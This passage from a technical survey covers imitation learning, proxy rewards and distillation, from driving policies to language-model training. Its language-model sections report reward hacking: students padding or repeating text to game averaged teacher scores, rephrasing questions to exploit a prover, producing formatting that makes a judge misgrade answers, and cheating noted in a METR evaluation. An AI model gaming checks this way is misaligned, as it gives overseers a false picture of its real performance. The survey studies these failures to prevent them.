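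Rita and colleagues support the method with experiments rather than a bound. If calibration is perfect, the policy's proxy return equals the expert's. By the identity used for AggreVaTe, the policy's true return falls short of the expert's by exactly T·G(π), the extra reward error the policy collects. Calibration removes the incentive to seek out overrated behaviour, but it doesn't make G small. In the road example, a car can swerve at once, stay on the verge for four more decisions, return to the road and then drive four times. Its proxy return is 5 × 1.2 + 4 = 10, the same as the expert's, but its true return is 4.

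In one experiment, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters completed film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. Maximising the reward without restriction produced high-scoring text that a judge model rated close to zero for naturalness. RCfD matched supervised fine-tuning on naturalness and produced positive reviews more reliably. A KL penalty could also give good results, but only after a search for the right strength.

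Summarising Reddit posts revealed a weakness. The proxy was a preference model that did not penalise length. In the table below, the judge rates verbosity from 0 to 1.

| Summaries | Proxy reward | Length in tokens | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 | 0.41 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.03 | 44 | 0.74 |
| Maximised reward, no penalty | 5.64 | 95 | 0.84 |
| RCfD, preference score only | 4.17 | 138 | 0.87 |
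| RCfD, preference score and length | 4.23 | 39 | 0.40 |

RCfD's summaries matched the demonstrations' score but were more than three times as long. Adding length as another quantity to match removed the difference without any tuning of weights. Calibration thus transfers only the features of the demonstrations that some reward measures. The summarisation results don't show that calibration prevents reward hacking, because unrestricted maximisation did no harm there, with the judge rating 99% of its summaries successful.

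### Offline learning with the wrong reward

Demonstrations can also restrict where a policy goes. Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed dataset, and most of its algorithms are pessimistic: they assign low value to actions whose consequences the data don't show. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained such algorithms with rewards that were zero everywhere, random or the negative of the true reward, and found that the algorithms often still learned good policies.

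Li and colleagues explain that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves the problem of maximising the reward in the data while never reaching a state or action outside the data. This constraint covers the whole future, so the learner tends to avoid even a recorded action if it leads to a state with no recorded continuation. They call this tendency a survival instinct.

The theorem also requires the dataset to have a positive bias. This bias is 1/ε if, for every reward r̂ in a given class, all policies that solve the constrained problem for r̂ come within ε of the best possible true return. When the bias is infinite, the learned policy's shortfall under the true reward goes to zero as the dataset and the degree of pessimism grow. A finite bias adds ε to the shortfall the guarantee allows. The reward class need not contain the true reward. The learned policy also rarely leaves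 the data, so it is safe if the data contain only safe states.

In the road example, suppose the dataset contains only the careful expert's episodes. Driving is the only way to stay within the data, so a pessimistic learner drives even if the proxy reward is 1.2 per step on the verge. If the dataset also includes complete episodes of drivers who stayed on the verge, the learner can follow them there and earn a true return of 0. If an instructor instead stops each recording as soon as the car swerves, the data contain no examples of continuing from the verge, so the learner avoids swerving, except perhaps at the last decision, when it doesn't need to continue.

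This last case is an example of length bias, in which longer recordings come from better behaviour. The drivers can be bad as long as someone cuts bad episodes short. Behaviour cloning would not work as well, because it would copy the swerves too. In a small grid world with a key to reach and lava to avoid, behaviour cloning failed, while a pessimistic learner reached the key with each of the three wrong rewards.

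Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 1,000, that two simulated robots stayed upright. The data came from moderately good policies, which kept the hopping robot upright for 457 steps and the walking robot for 840. ATAC is a provably pessimistic algorithm, and CQL is a popular one that lowers its value estimates for actions outside the data.

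| Robot and algorithm | True reward | Zero | Random | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ATAC | 808 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| Hopper, CQL | 851 | 595 | 447 | 962 |
| Walker, ATAC | 977 | 1,000 | 998 | 1,000 |
| Walker, CQL | 991 | 105 | 87 | 322 |

The choice of algorithm therefore matters a great deal, and so does the dataset. Episodes of a simulated running robot always last 1,000 steps, so they have no length bias. On a mixture of mediocre and expert data for this robot, CQL scored 75 with the true reward but 42 with that reward negated, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. On data from random policies, it scored 31 with the true reward and between −5 and 1 with the wrong ones. More varied data also weakened the effect on the other robots, because the data showed more ways to survive without doing the task.

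The designers' knowledge of the true goal still shaped these experiments, through the choice of data and settings instead of the reward. For each dataset and wrong reward, Li and colleagues used the true score to choose among up to four degrees of pessimism. Before training the hopping and walking robots on wrong rewards, they removed from the data the moments when the robot fell. In 15 tasks with a robot arm, they ended episodes at the goal and marked these endings in the data. They note that without such marks, successes and failures would have the same length and the data would generally have no positive bias.

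This dependence on data can also preserve social biases in the dataset. Relabelling the dataset with a better reward may not remove them, because the learner still has to stay close to the data.

### Driving on a reward for not crashing

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, applied the division of labour between reward and demonstrations to driving. At Waymo and Google, they used more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco. Their reward started to fall when the car came within a metre of another vehicle or of the road's edge. It omitted progress, comfort and traffic rules, which the policy was to learn from the recordings. The method, BC-SAC, maximises

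expected total reward + λ·(average of ln π(a|s) over the recorded decisions).

The imitation term applies in states that the recordings cover, while the reward dominates in unfamiliar ones. To see what each signal contributed, the researchers also trained policies on imitation alone and on the reward alone (SAC). MGAIL is an imitation method that runs the learner in a simulator and matches its behaviour to the recordings. All policies in the table trained on the hardest tenth of the data. A 10-second segment counts as a failure if the vehicle collides with something or leaves the road. Progress is the distance covered along the route relative to the human driver.

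| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only (SAC) | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Both (BC-SAC) | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

In the hardest segments, combining imitation with the reward led to 38% fewer failures than the better imitation method and 40% fewer than the reward alone. Over all segments, however, MGAIL had slightly fewer failures than the combination. Progress, which the reward omitted, fell to 71% when the reward was the only signal. Adding imitation restored much of it, but the combined policy's progress was still 10 percentage points lower than behaviour cloning's. Adding a small reward for progress significantly increased progress with little effect on safety, while a large one made performance worse.

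A manual review of 40 failures each from BC-SAC and MGAIL shows a similar effect for traffic rules. BC-SAC clipped another object 8 times and left the road twice, compared with 16 and 8 times for MGAIL. However, 7 of BC-SAC's failures involved moving into another lane, compared with none for MGAIL. In another 15, a simulated car hit the car BC-SAC was driving, compared with 6 for MGAIL. The simulated cars replayed recordings and could not react, so some of these collisions might not happen on a real road.

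Lu and colleagues prove no performance bound, but the imitation term implies one. Let K be KL(expert‖π) over a whole episode. For a deterministic expert with a finite set of actions, this is the policy's total supervised loss per episode, which designers can estimate from recordings they held back from training. Pinsker's inequality works in this direction too, so

J(π) ≥ J(expert) − R·√(K/2),

where R is the range of the true return. The inequality holds for every reward, including the true one, and it compares the policy with the expert directly instead of with a reference policy.

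But a 10-second segment contains 150 time steps, so an average loss of 0.0133 nats per step is enough to make the bound vacuous. This direction of KL divergence also protects only weakly against rare disasters. A policy that in 10% of episodes does something the expert would never do, and otherwise matches the expert exactly, has a K of only 0.105 nats. A reward that penalises collisions supplies information about these rare events.

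### An expert at the controls

Guardian methods, like DAgger, bring in the expert while the learner acts. The expert intervenes during reinforcement learning so that the learner can explore without causing accidents.

In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021), the learner proposes an action at every step. If the expert's policy would choose this action with probability at least η, the car carries it out. Otherwise the expert chooses an action and the system records a takeover, so a higher η means more takeovers. The learner trains on the reward from all steps, with an extra term that raises the estimated value of the expert's actions during takeovers and lowers the estimated value of the actions the learner proposed.

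The theorem assumes that in every state, the expert's chance of an unsafe action is at most ε. The expected discounted number of failures during training is then at most

ε/(1−γ) · (1 + 1/η + γ·K_η/(1−γ)),

where K_η is the size of the largest set of actions that the expert accepts in any state. It shrinks as η rises. The bound counts true failures and doesn't involve the training reward, so it holds however wrong that reward is.

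A simpler limit holds when the set of actions is finite. The car takes the learner's action only if the expert would choose it with probability at least η, so the mixture of learner and expert never takes an action more than 1/η times as often as the expert would in the same state. This cap on probability ratios, like a quantilizer's, limits the chance of failure to ε/η per step. With ε = 0.0001, η = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted total is at most 0.1, compared with 0.01 for an expert who drives alone.

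The argument fails for continuous actions such as steering angles, where η applies to a probability density. Suppose the expert spreads its choices evenly over a range of angles, and one angle in a thousand is unsafe. The expert accepts the whole range, so it never takes over from a learner that always picks the unsafe angle, and that learner crashes every time. The bound therefore also needs a limit on how narrowly the learner can concentrate its actions, but the theorem's statement omits this limit.

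An action-based rule also blocks improvements that the expert wouldn't have chosen. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023) does not assume that the teacher is optimal. The teacher first drives alone to provide data for a value estimate, and the system then uses estimated values to choose whose action to carry out. This lets a student outperform a weak teacher, but it makes the decision to intervene depend on the training reward again.

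Suppose the rule accepts any action that looks no worse than the teacher's, assuming the teacher takes over afterwards. In the road example, it behaves like AggreVaTe, blocking an early swerve when the reward on the verge is 1.2 per step but allowing it when the reward is 2.2. An action-based rule would block the swerve in both cases.

### Taking over too late

The theorem of Peng and colleagues requires the expert to be safe in every state, including states the learner has steered the car into. Recent work on driving suggests that experts often don't meet this requirement. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) examines an expert program with a nearly perfect record on a standard driving benchmark, simulating its plan from states shortly before a takeover. In about 30% of cases, the car was still heading for a collision.

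If ε is 0.3 in such states, a guardian's bound guarantees almost nothing. The same result weakens DAgger's guarantee, because u, the largest cost of a single deviation, includes a crash that the expert can't prevent.

*RoG-DAgger* identifies three causes. The expert considers only a restricted set of paths and speeds, the takeover may come at the wrong time, and the expert sees things that the learner's cameras don't. Taking over earlier leaves more room to recover, but the learner then sees fewer of the situations that its own mistakes produce. The paper therefore bases the takeover trigger on whether the expert can still solve the situation.

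*TakeAD* (2025) uses a simpler rule. A rule-based expert runs alongside the learned driving policy and can take control for a fixed 2 seconds when it detects a risk of collision. *TakeAD* then uses the recordings to fine-tune the policy on preferences. The fixed period makes data collection easy, but the car may not have recovered by the end if the expert stepped in late.

### After the expert leaves

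A guardian's safety bound covers the learner and expert acting together, so it no longer applies once the expert is removed. In the road example, a learner could propose swerving at every step. An expert who never swerves would reject each proposal and drive instead, and the logged return would be a perfect 10 under both rewards. The same learner would swerve immediately without the expert. DAgger also mixes the two during data collection, but its bound covers the learner alone because the expert's share shrinks towards zero.

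Reinforcement learning can teach a learner to depend on the expert, since a learner that provokes takeovers collects the reward the expert earns. Peng and colleagues therefore limit the number of takeovers per episode. They subtract a penalty for each one and adjust its size with a feedback controller, because simpler adjustments made training unstable. They report safer driving in a simulator than with earlier methods, both during training and afterwards, when the learner drives alone.

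The number of takeovers also gives a bound that survives the expert's departure. Let c be the average number of takeovers per episode for the final policy, and compare episodes with and without the guardian. The two are identical until the first takeover, and the probability that an episode contains one is at most c. Therefore

J(learner alone) ≥ J(learner with guardian) − R·c,

where R is again the range of the true return. With a range of 10 and one takeover in 20 episodes, the learner loses at most 0.5 when the expert leaves. Once c reaches 1, the bound guarantees nothing. It also assumes that the learner later faces the same conditions as in the episodes used to measure c.

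*RLIF* (2023) goes further and derives the whole reward from the expert's decisions to intervene. It needs neither the true reward nor a nearly optimal expert, since someone who can't drive well may still recognise trouble. The learner still has to act in the real environment during training, and the reinforcement learning algorithm must handle a mixture of the learner's data and the expert's.

Under such a reward, learning to avoid takeovers reduces c directly. But a fault the expert never notices doesn't cause a takeover. A driver who watches only for collisions would let the car speed or block a junction, and a policy trained on that driver's takeovers could reach c = 0 while doing both. The bound would still hold, but the return with the guardian present would already be low.

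## Teacher feedback and checked rewards in language-model training

DAgger and the guardian methods need an expert who is available throughout training. For a language model, a larger or better-trained model can fill that role and assess every word the learner writes. Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning with rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a final answer is correct or a program passes its tests. The guarantees depend mainly on the quality of the feedback when an expert model provides it, and on which outputs the check accepts when the reward is automatic.

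Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. The learner is called the student, and the expert is called the teacher. The table lists five methods from 2023 to 2026 that follow DAgger or AggreVaTe.

| Method | Ancestor | Who writes the text | What the student learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | DAgger | Student | Teacher's probability for each token |
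| Mixed turns | DAgger | Student and teacher, at random | Teacher's choice at every turn |
| Expert corrections | DAgger, with AggreVaTe's handover | Student, then teacher | Teacher's turns in successful attempts |
| Guided generation | AggreVaTe | Student, then a guide model | Reward for the finished text |
| Step rewards | AggreVaTe | Student | Change in another model's chance of success |

### Scoring every token

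In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response, and the teacher computes its own probability for each token. The reward for a token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's, and no other reward is necessary. On average, this reward equals −KL(student‖teacher), which reaches its maximum of zero when the two models agree. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* names DAgger as an inspiration and notes that software for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs only a one-line change, replacing the reference policy with the teacher.

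Training takes less compute when the model gets feedback on every token. The Qwen team reported that reinforcement learning raised a model's score on AIME'24, a mathematics test, from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. Thinking Machines Lab used on-policy distillation to raise an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 60% to 70% in about 150 updates. These figures leave out the compute used to train the teacher. According to Fu, Huang and colleagues, public reports on Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 describe on-policy distillation or close variants.

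Suppose the student's complete responses are K nats from the teacher's. The argument that limited the loss relative to a reference policy then gives

J(student) ≥ J(teacher) − R·√(K/2),

where R is the range of the true reward. As with DAgger, the bound needs no correction for reward errors. Its weakness is the long horizon. For a response of 10,000 tokens, the bound is informative only if the average divergence is below 0.0002 nats per token.

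Thinking Machines Lab calls the KL reward "unhackable" in the sense that a low divergence always means behaviour that is likely under the teacher. The inequality supports this for the divergence of whole responses, but the training objective uses each token's reward to adjust only the choice of that token, not the earlier choices that led to it. A student can therefore follow the teacher into a line of reasoning that it cannot complete, like the learner that copied the expert's turn onto a narrow road between cliffs. Thinking Machines Lab also tried counting the rewards of later tokens but found no improvement.

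### A student that cannot copy its teacher

Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, study students that may be too limited to reproduce the teacher. They look for algorithms that guarantee

L(student) ≤ C₁·L(best student in the class) + C₂·log(|Π|/δ)/N

with probability at least 1−δ. Here L is the KL divergence from the teacher over a whole episode, N is the number of episodes and |Π| is the number of students in the class. They prove that common training objectives, including DAgger-like ones, can fail badly because they judge every candidate on text that earlier students wrote.

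To illustrate the problem with the road example, suppose the teacher swerves once in 100,000 decisions and only two students are available. The careful student copies the teacher on the road but would behave very differently on the verge, where it diverges from the teacher by 20 nats. The reckless student swerves half the time, so it diverges by about 5 nats on the road, but it copies the teacher on the verge.

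If training starts with the reckless student, half of its episodes reach the verge. On these data the careful student's average loss is 10 nats and the reckless student's is 5, so training keeps the reckless one. On its own episodes, the careful student's average loss would be only 0.0002 nats. DAgger's bound still holds, but it is weak because even the best student has a large loss on the collected states.

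Liu and colleagues correct this by giving less weight to any text that a candidate would write less often than the student that wrote it. They also cap the loss per episode. The careful student's behaviour on the verge then has almost no effect. With these changes the algorithm achieves the best possible constants, though these may grow with the horizon.

The amount of data needed can also depend on the size of the vocabulary. A teacher may reveal its probabilities for all tokens, or only for the token the student chose, as in Thinking Machines Lab's version. If it reveals them all, text written by the student and text written by the teacher support equally strong guarantees. If it reveals only the chosen token's probability, learning from the student's text can require much more data than learning from the teacher's. In the worst case, the data needed grows almost in proportion to the number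 of possible tokens, provided the class of students is large and varied enough. Text written by the teacher directly shows which tokens the teacher prefers, but a student learning from its own text never learns the probability of a preferred token it doesn't try.

Training on student-written text has a clear advantage when the teacher makes random mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) studies students that try to match what a noisy teacher would do without the noise. In this setting, learning from the teacher's text can require a number of samples that grows exponentially with the horizon, while a variant of on-policy distillation needs only polynomially many. For example, a teacher that makes a mistake at 5% of steps produces a 100-step demonstration without mistakes only 0.6% of the time.

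### Teachers on the wrong path

DAgger's guarantee is useful only if the expert can recover from the states the learner reaches, but a teacher model may continue the student's mistakes. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher gives low probability to the words that begin the wrong approach, but the student receives almost no penalty for the wrong final answer, because it follows predictably from the text before it.

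*Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes the teacher's probabilities after such an error as a mixture of continuing the failed reasoning and turning back. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measures the effect by cutting off students' responses at different points and letting the teacher finish them. When the student's reasoning was incorrect, the teacher's accuracy fell markedly as the student's part grew longer. The paper proposes training on the whole response when the student succeeds, but only on the first part when it fails. Training then depends on an answer check again, so a wrong check can affect what the student learns.

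*Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) trained an already capable student only on problems it had failed. The student's KL divergence from the teacher fell during training, but its accuracy on held-out problems also fell. Adding the reference solutions as direct supervision did not fix the drop in accuracy.

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) bounds the student's shortfall from the teacher in terms of the teacher's ability to recover, how variable the teacher's behaviour is, and how well the situations that student and teacher encounter overlap. The bound doesn't remove the difficulty, but it identifies what designers would need to measure. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, likewise focus on when a teacher's guidance remains reliable.

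### Exploiting the teacher's score

Adding text to a response can lower its average KL divergence per token, but not its total. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines training that averages the token rewards over the length of the response. Suppose a student's first 100 tokens have a total reward of −50, an average of −0.5. If the student adds 900 tokens on which it agrees with the teacher, the average rises to −0.05, although the first 100 tokens are no better. A student can also raise its average by stopping early after a favourable start. Both patterns appeared in the experiments, and the average reward kept rising while performance dropped.

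Repetition incurs little penalty even when the total counts. If the teacher would begin a repetitive loop once in 1,000 responses and the student always does, starting the loop adds 6.9 nats. Once the loop has started, the teacher may also predict more repetition, so continuing adds little more. The same effect helped the silent teacher in the Mixtral experiment.

*Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a student that kept checking its work after it had effectively reached an answer. It later produced repetitive and malformed text, and the teacher still gave many of these tokens a high probability. The student may have learned some of the excessive checking from the teacher.

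*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares a successful run with a failed one. In the successful run, accuracy rose by 16.2 points, and the student's behaviour closely matched the teacher's. In the failed run, the student concentrated on a narrow set of pathological outputs, even though it had learned to distinguish responses the teacher scored highly from those the teacher scored poorly. The failure therefore came from the score, not an inability to learn it.

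### Coding agents

A coding agent may take up to 80 turns to read files, run tests and repair a program, so early mistakes can compound. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, argue that on-policy distillation starts badly on such tasks because a weak student's early attempts often fail, and the teacher's feedback mainly covers unproductive work. The method also needs the teacher's token probabilities, which are unavailable for closed models such as Gemini.

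Their alternative, the mixed-turn method, follows DAgger closely, with teacher and student sharing the turns of each attempt. In a second version, the student starts each attempt and the teacher finishes it. This version collects states as AggreVaTe does, but still trains the student on the teacher's actions rather than the teacher's cost-to-go.

Li and colleagues used a 30-billion-parameter teacher to train students with 4 and 8 billion parameters. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the smaller student solved 27.3% of the problems when trained with the mixed-turn method and 23.4% with on-policy distillation. The larger student solved 29.8% and 26.2%. On 100 other held-out tasks, the smaller student solved 17 with the mixed-turn method and the larger solved 19, while both solved 16 with on-policy distillation.

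DAgger's original bound is nearly useless for these agents because an action is now a whole turn of possibly many tokens. Two models rarely write exactly the same turn, so their rate of disagreement is close to 100% even if most differences are in wording. A useful guarantee would have to be based on the distance between probability distributions, which brings back the problem of long responses.

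In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) have the student hand over to the expert once per attempt, at a random turn. They keep only attempts that pass all the unit tests and train the student only on the expert's part. They acknowledge that DAgger's no-regret guarantee does not carry over, because the expert's actions determine the states after the handover. In exchange, they get a finished attempt that they can test.

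The tests are a proxy, but if a share q of the attempts passes, filtering makes no attempt more than 1/q times as common in the data. With a pass rate of 40%, a faulty solution that passes becomes at most 2.5 times as common. A quantilizer has the same kind of cap, but here the cap applies to the training data rather than the trained model, and repeated rounds of filtering can multiply it.

Some attempts passed the tests but contained long repetitive loops, and training on them could severely degrade the student. Lauffer and colleagues therefore removed attempts with three identical actions in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands.

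Their 32-billion-parameter model solved 40.0% of SWE-bench Verified. A comparison model trained on expert demonstrations solved 36.4% when they tested it, but its developers had reported 40.2%, so whether their model did better depends on which figure is used. With 7 billion parameters, their model solved 20.8%, while the comparison model had a reported score of 15.2%.

### Letting a guide finish the text

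Before these agent experiments, Chang, Brantley and colleagues (2023) adapted AggreVaTeD and LOLS to text in *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM*. Text suits such methods because a program can restart from any unfinished sentence by copying it. They used a supervised model as the guide and scored the finished texts with a sentiment classifier, text-similarity measures or a learned reward model.

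In the AggreVaTeD version, the student begins each output and the guide finishes it. AggreVaTe's bound applies, with the guide as the expert. If the learning updates achieve no regret and the policy class contains the guide, at least one policy in the sequence does as well as the guide on the training reward. The bound assumes this is the true reward, but the experiments optimised proxy rewards, so the true reward may again be lower by T·G.

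A second algorithm, PPO++, reverses the roles in some episodes, so that the guide begins and the student finishes, as in NRPI. Its bound compares the student with the best possible policy, but requires the guide to reach the text that this policy would write. If the guide gives each token of that text half the probability that the best policy does, then after 50 tokens it reaches the text about 10¹⁵ times less often than the best policy does. A third algorithm runs AggreVaTeD first and then PPO++, much as LOKI switches from imitation to reinforcement learning.

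The table gives results for summarising Reddit posts. A separate language model judged how often a summary was better than a human-preferred one. PPO is an ordinary policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update.

| Method | Training reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.68 | 44.3% |
| AggreVaTeD | 5.93 | 49.0% |
| PPO | 6.01 | 54.3% |
| PPO++ | 6.11 | 55.0% |

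AggreVaTeD beat the supervised model but not PPO, which fits the limits of one-step improvement. PPO and PPO++ differed only slightly, and each method was run only once. In a separate test of the regularisation terms, changing the strength of the KL penalty made relatively little difference, but weakening the term that rewards imitation of the demonstrations made the models far worse at predicting human-written text. Chang and colleagues thus found that the demonstrations were a more important restraint than the KL penalty.

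### Rewarding progress

A check on the final answer doesn't show which step of a solution was useful. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) therefore add a reward for each step, equal to the change in the chance that another model, which they call the prover, reaches the correct answer. The step reward is the prover's advantage, and AggreVaTe similarly uses the expert's advantage. But here the student also trains on the final result, so it can surpass the prover.

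The prover doesn't need to be a good problem-solver. A very strong one can succeed after almost any step, so its advantages are close to zero and the student learns little from them. One way to build a prover is to sample K solutions from a model and count a success if any of them is correct. If a step raises the model's chance of success from 10% to 20%, a prover with four samples goes from a 34% chance to 59%. With 32 samples, it goes only from 97% to 99.9%. In the experiments with search, four samples worked best in most cases.

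When the step reward was the prover's chance of success itself, students trained with strong provers learned to rephrase the question without solving it, a form of reward hacking. A strong prover can still solve a rephrased question, so each such step earns a high reward. Rewarding the change in that chance avoids this. It is a form of potential-based shaping, so extra steps cannot increase the total reward if the chances of success are exact. In practice, a trained network estimates them, and its errors may not cancel.

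If the answer check accepts some wrong solutions, the step reward favours a move towards one only if that move makes the prover more likely to finish it. This resembles the protection that AggreVaTe's expert provides. The final reward has no such restriction, so the student can still discover the exploit by itself.

On Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, Setlur and colleagues' method achieved over 7% higher accuracy than reinforcement learning on the final reward alone, and reached the same accuracy about six times faster. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both students. Setlur and colleagues measured success by correct final answers, so their experiments do not show what happens when the check is wrong. Viano and colleagues' theory predicts advantages from learning an expert's values, but they leave testing this in distillation to future work.

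### When a check decides

A rule that compares the final answer with a known solution is often more reliable than a learned reward model, but it can still reward the wrong behaviour. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon by how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks the model can complete. In June 2026 it put the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and at over 270 hours if it counts as success. METR did not consider either figure robust. This was an evaluation, so it does not show which part of training led to the cheating or whether a KL penalty would have prevented it.

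When the reward is pass-or-fail, changing the KL penalty's strength β changes how many responses fail, but not the ratio of exploits to genuine solutions among those that pass. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor proportional to exp(r̂/β). All passing responses have r̂ = 1, so the policy multiplies the probabilities of the exploits and genuine solutions among them by the same factor.

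Suppose the reference policy solves a problem genuinely in 9.9% of attempts, passes through an exploit in 0.1% and otherwise fails.

| Policy | Genuine | Exploit | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 9.9% | 0.1% | 90% |
| β = 1 | 23% | 0.2% | 77% |
| β = 0.1 | 99% | 1% | almost 0 |

Weakening the penalty raises the shares of both genuine solutions and exploits. If an exploit is no worse than a failed attempt, the ideal policy cannot do worse than the reference policy on this problem. This may not hold if exploits do more harm than failed attempts, or if the check rejects many good solutions.

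Hard problems are more worrying. If the reference policy finds a genuine solution once in 100,000 attempts and an exploit once in 1,000, about 99% of its passing responses are exploits, whatever the value of β. A policy that always passes will then mostly produce exploits, even if it stays as close to the reference policy as possible. Such problems need a better check, because the KL penalty does not distinguish genuine solutions from exploits.

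### How far on-policy training moves

If the reference policy passes with probability p, the nearest policy that always passes keeps the passing responses in their original proportions. Its KL divergence from the reference is ln(1/p), which is 0.7 nats for p = 0.5 and 2.3 nats for p = 0.1. Training on another model's correct answers can require a much larger change, because the reference policy may rarely write them.

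*RL's Razor* (2025) compares methods that train on the model's own outputs with methods that use outside examples. On a science question-answering task, GRPO and a simple method that trains only on the model's own correct answers produced models that diverged significantly less from the starting model than supervised training did at the same accuracy. This divergence also predicted the amount of forgetting on other tasks.

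The direction of the KL divergence offers another explanation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) points out that supervised training minimises KL(target‖policy), which penalises a policy for missing any part of the target distribution. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(policy‖target), where the target is the policy that best balances the reward and the penalty. A policy can keep this second divergence low by concentrating on a part of the target it already covers.

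These findings concern forgetting rather than reward hacking, and they describe what training tends to do without setting a limit. Every policy that passes all the checks earns the same reward, so the reward does not favor the one closest to the starting policy. Developers who drop the penalty can still measure the divergence K and apply the bound R·√(K/2), but nothing in the objective keeps K small.

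### With and without the KL penalty

Developers disagree about whether to use the penalty with rule-based rewards. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams dropped it, while the Kimi team kept it to keep training stable. Those who drop it generally want the model to move further from its starting point.

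Ackermann and colleagues tested the choice on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with Qwen2.5 models of two sizes. In some runs a rule checked the answer, and in others a small language model, given the correct answer, scored it from 1 to 5. The table shows true accuracy after training, averaged over three runs for the smaller model.

| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
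|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the KL penalty reduced the smaller model's accuracy and made almost no difference to the larger one's. With the judge and no penalty, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. This was reward hacking in the strict sense, because models in the judge runs without a penalty learned to produce odd formatting that caused the judge to misgrade answers, and the judge's scores rose sharply.

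The contrast fits the analysis of pass-or-fail rewards. If a judge scores exploits higher than ordinary answers, a policy can raise their relative probability, and a stronger KL penalty limits this effect. A rule that scores exploits and genuine solutions equally does not let the policy favour exploits in this way. However, the experiment does not test this explanation cleanly, because the rule-based reward also included marks for format, and the smaller model concentrated too much on those marks when trained without regularisation.

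Even correct rewards can lead to uneven improvement. On MATH, a harder set of problems, training without a penalty raised accuracy on the most difficult fifth from 11.7% to 15.2% after 250 steps, but that accuracy then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. Accuracy on the easiest fifth rose slightly over the same period. Ackermann and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking, but accuracy in both groups stayed above its starting level.

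### Penalising steep rewards

The gradient penalty in the table discourages policies whose proxy return changes sharply when their parameters change. The objective is

J_r̂(π) − γ·‖∇J_r̂(π)‖²,

where ∇J_r̂ is the gradient of the proxy return and γ sets the strength of the penalty. An extra gradient calculation at slightly shifted parameters is enough to estimate its effect. In one experiment this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which mattered little because generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

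The argument for the method assumes that the true reward changes gradually between similar responses. Under this assumption, a proxy that gives two similar responses very different scores must be wrong about at least one of them. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the proxy's error in predicting preferences grows with the probability that the policy produces such pairs. They also show that policies at flatter maxima produce fewer such pairs, but this result covers only continuous actions drawn from a normal distribution. Language models choose among discrete tokens, so the evidence for language models is experimental.

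Ackermann and colleagues also tested a method that keeps the KL penalty but regularly replaces the reference policy with the current one. In theory, i rounds with strength β lead to the same best policy as one round with strength β/i. In the earlier three-response example, four rounds at β = 1 would therefore raise the probability of the exploit to 96%. The method raised a 1-billion-parameter summarisation model's win rate, as judged by a separate reward model, from 62.2% to 78.1%. Weakening the penalty instead could not match this gain. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to long training within each round, which moved the policy to flatter regions where the proxy was more accurate. For one larger model, the resets made almost no difference.

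On a test of general instructions, the gradient penalty also beat the KL penalty at all three model sizes, for example by 59.2% to 52.8% at 3 billion parameters. However, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the training preferences and also judged the results, so a fault in its preferences would have affected both training and evaluation.

The gradient penalty would not help in the road example. A policy that has settled on the verge receives a steady 1.2 per step. Small changes in its parameters barely affect that return, so its gradient is close to zero and it incurs almost no penalty, although its true return is 0. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour a proxy's flat but incorrect maxima, and could even cause reward hacking where such maxima exist, but they did not observe this in their experiments.
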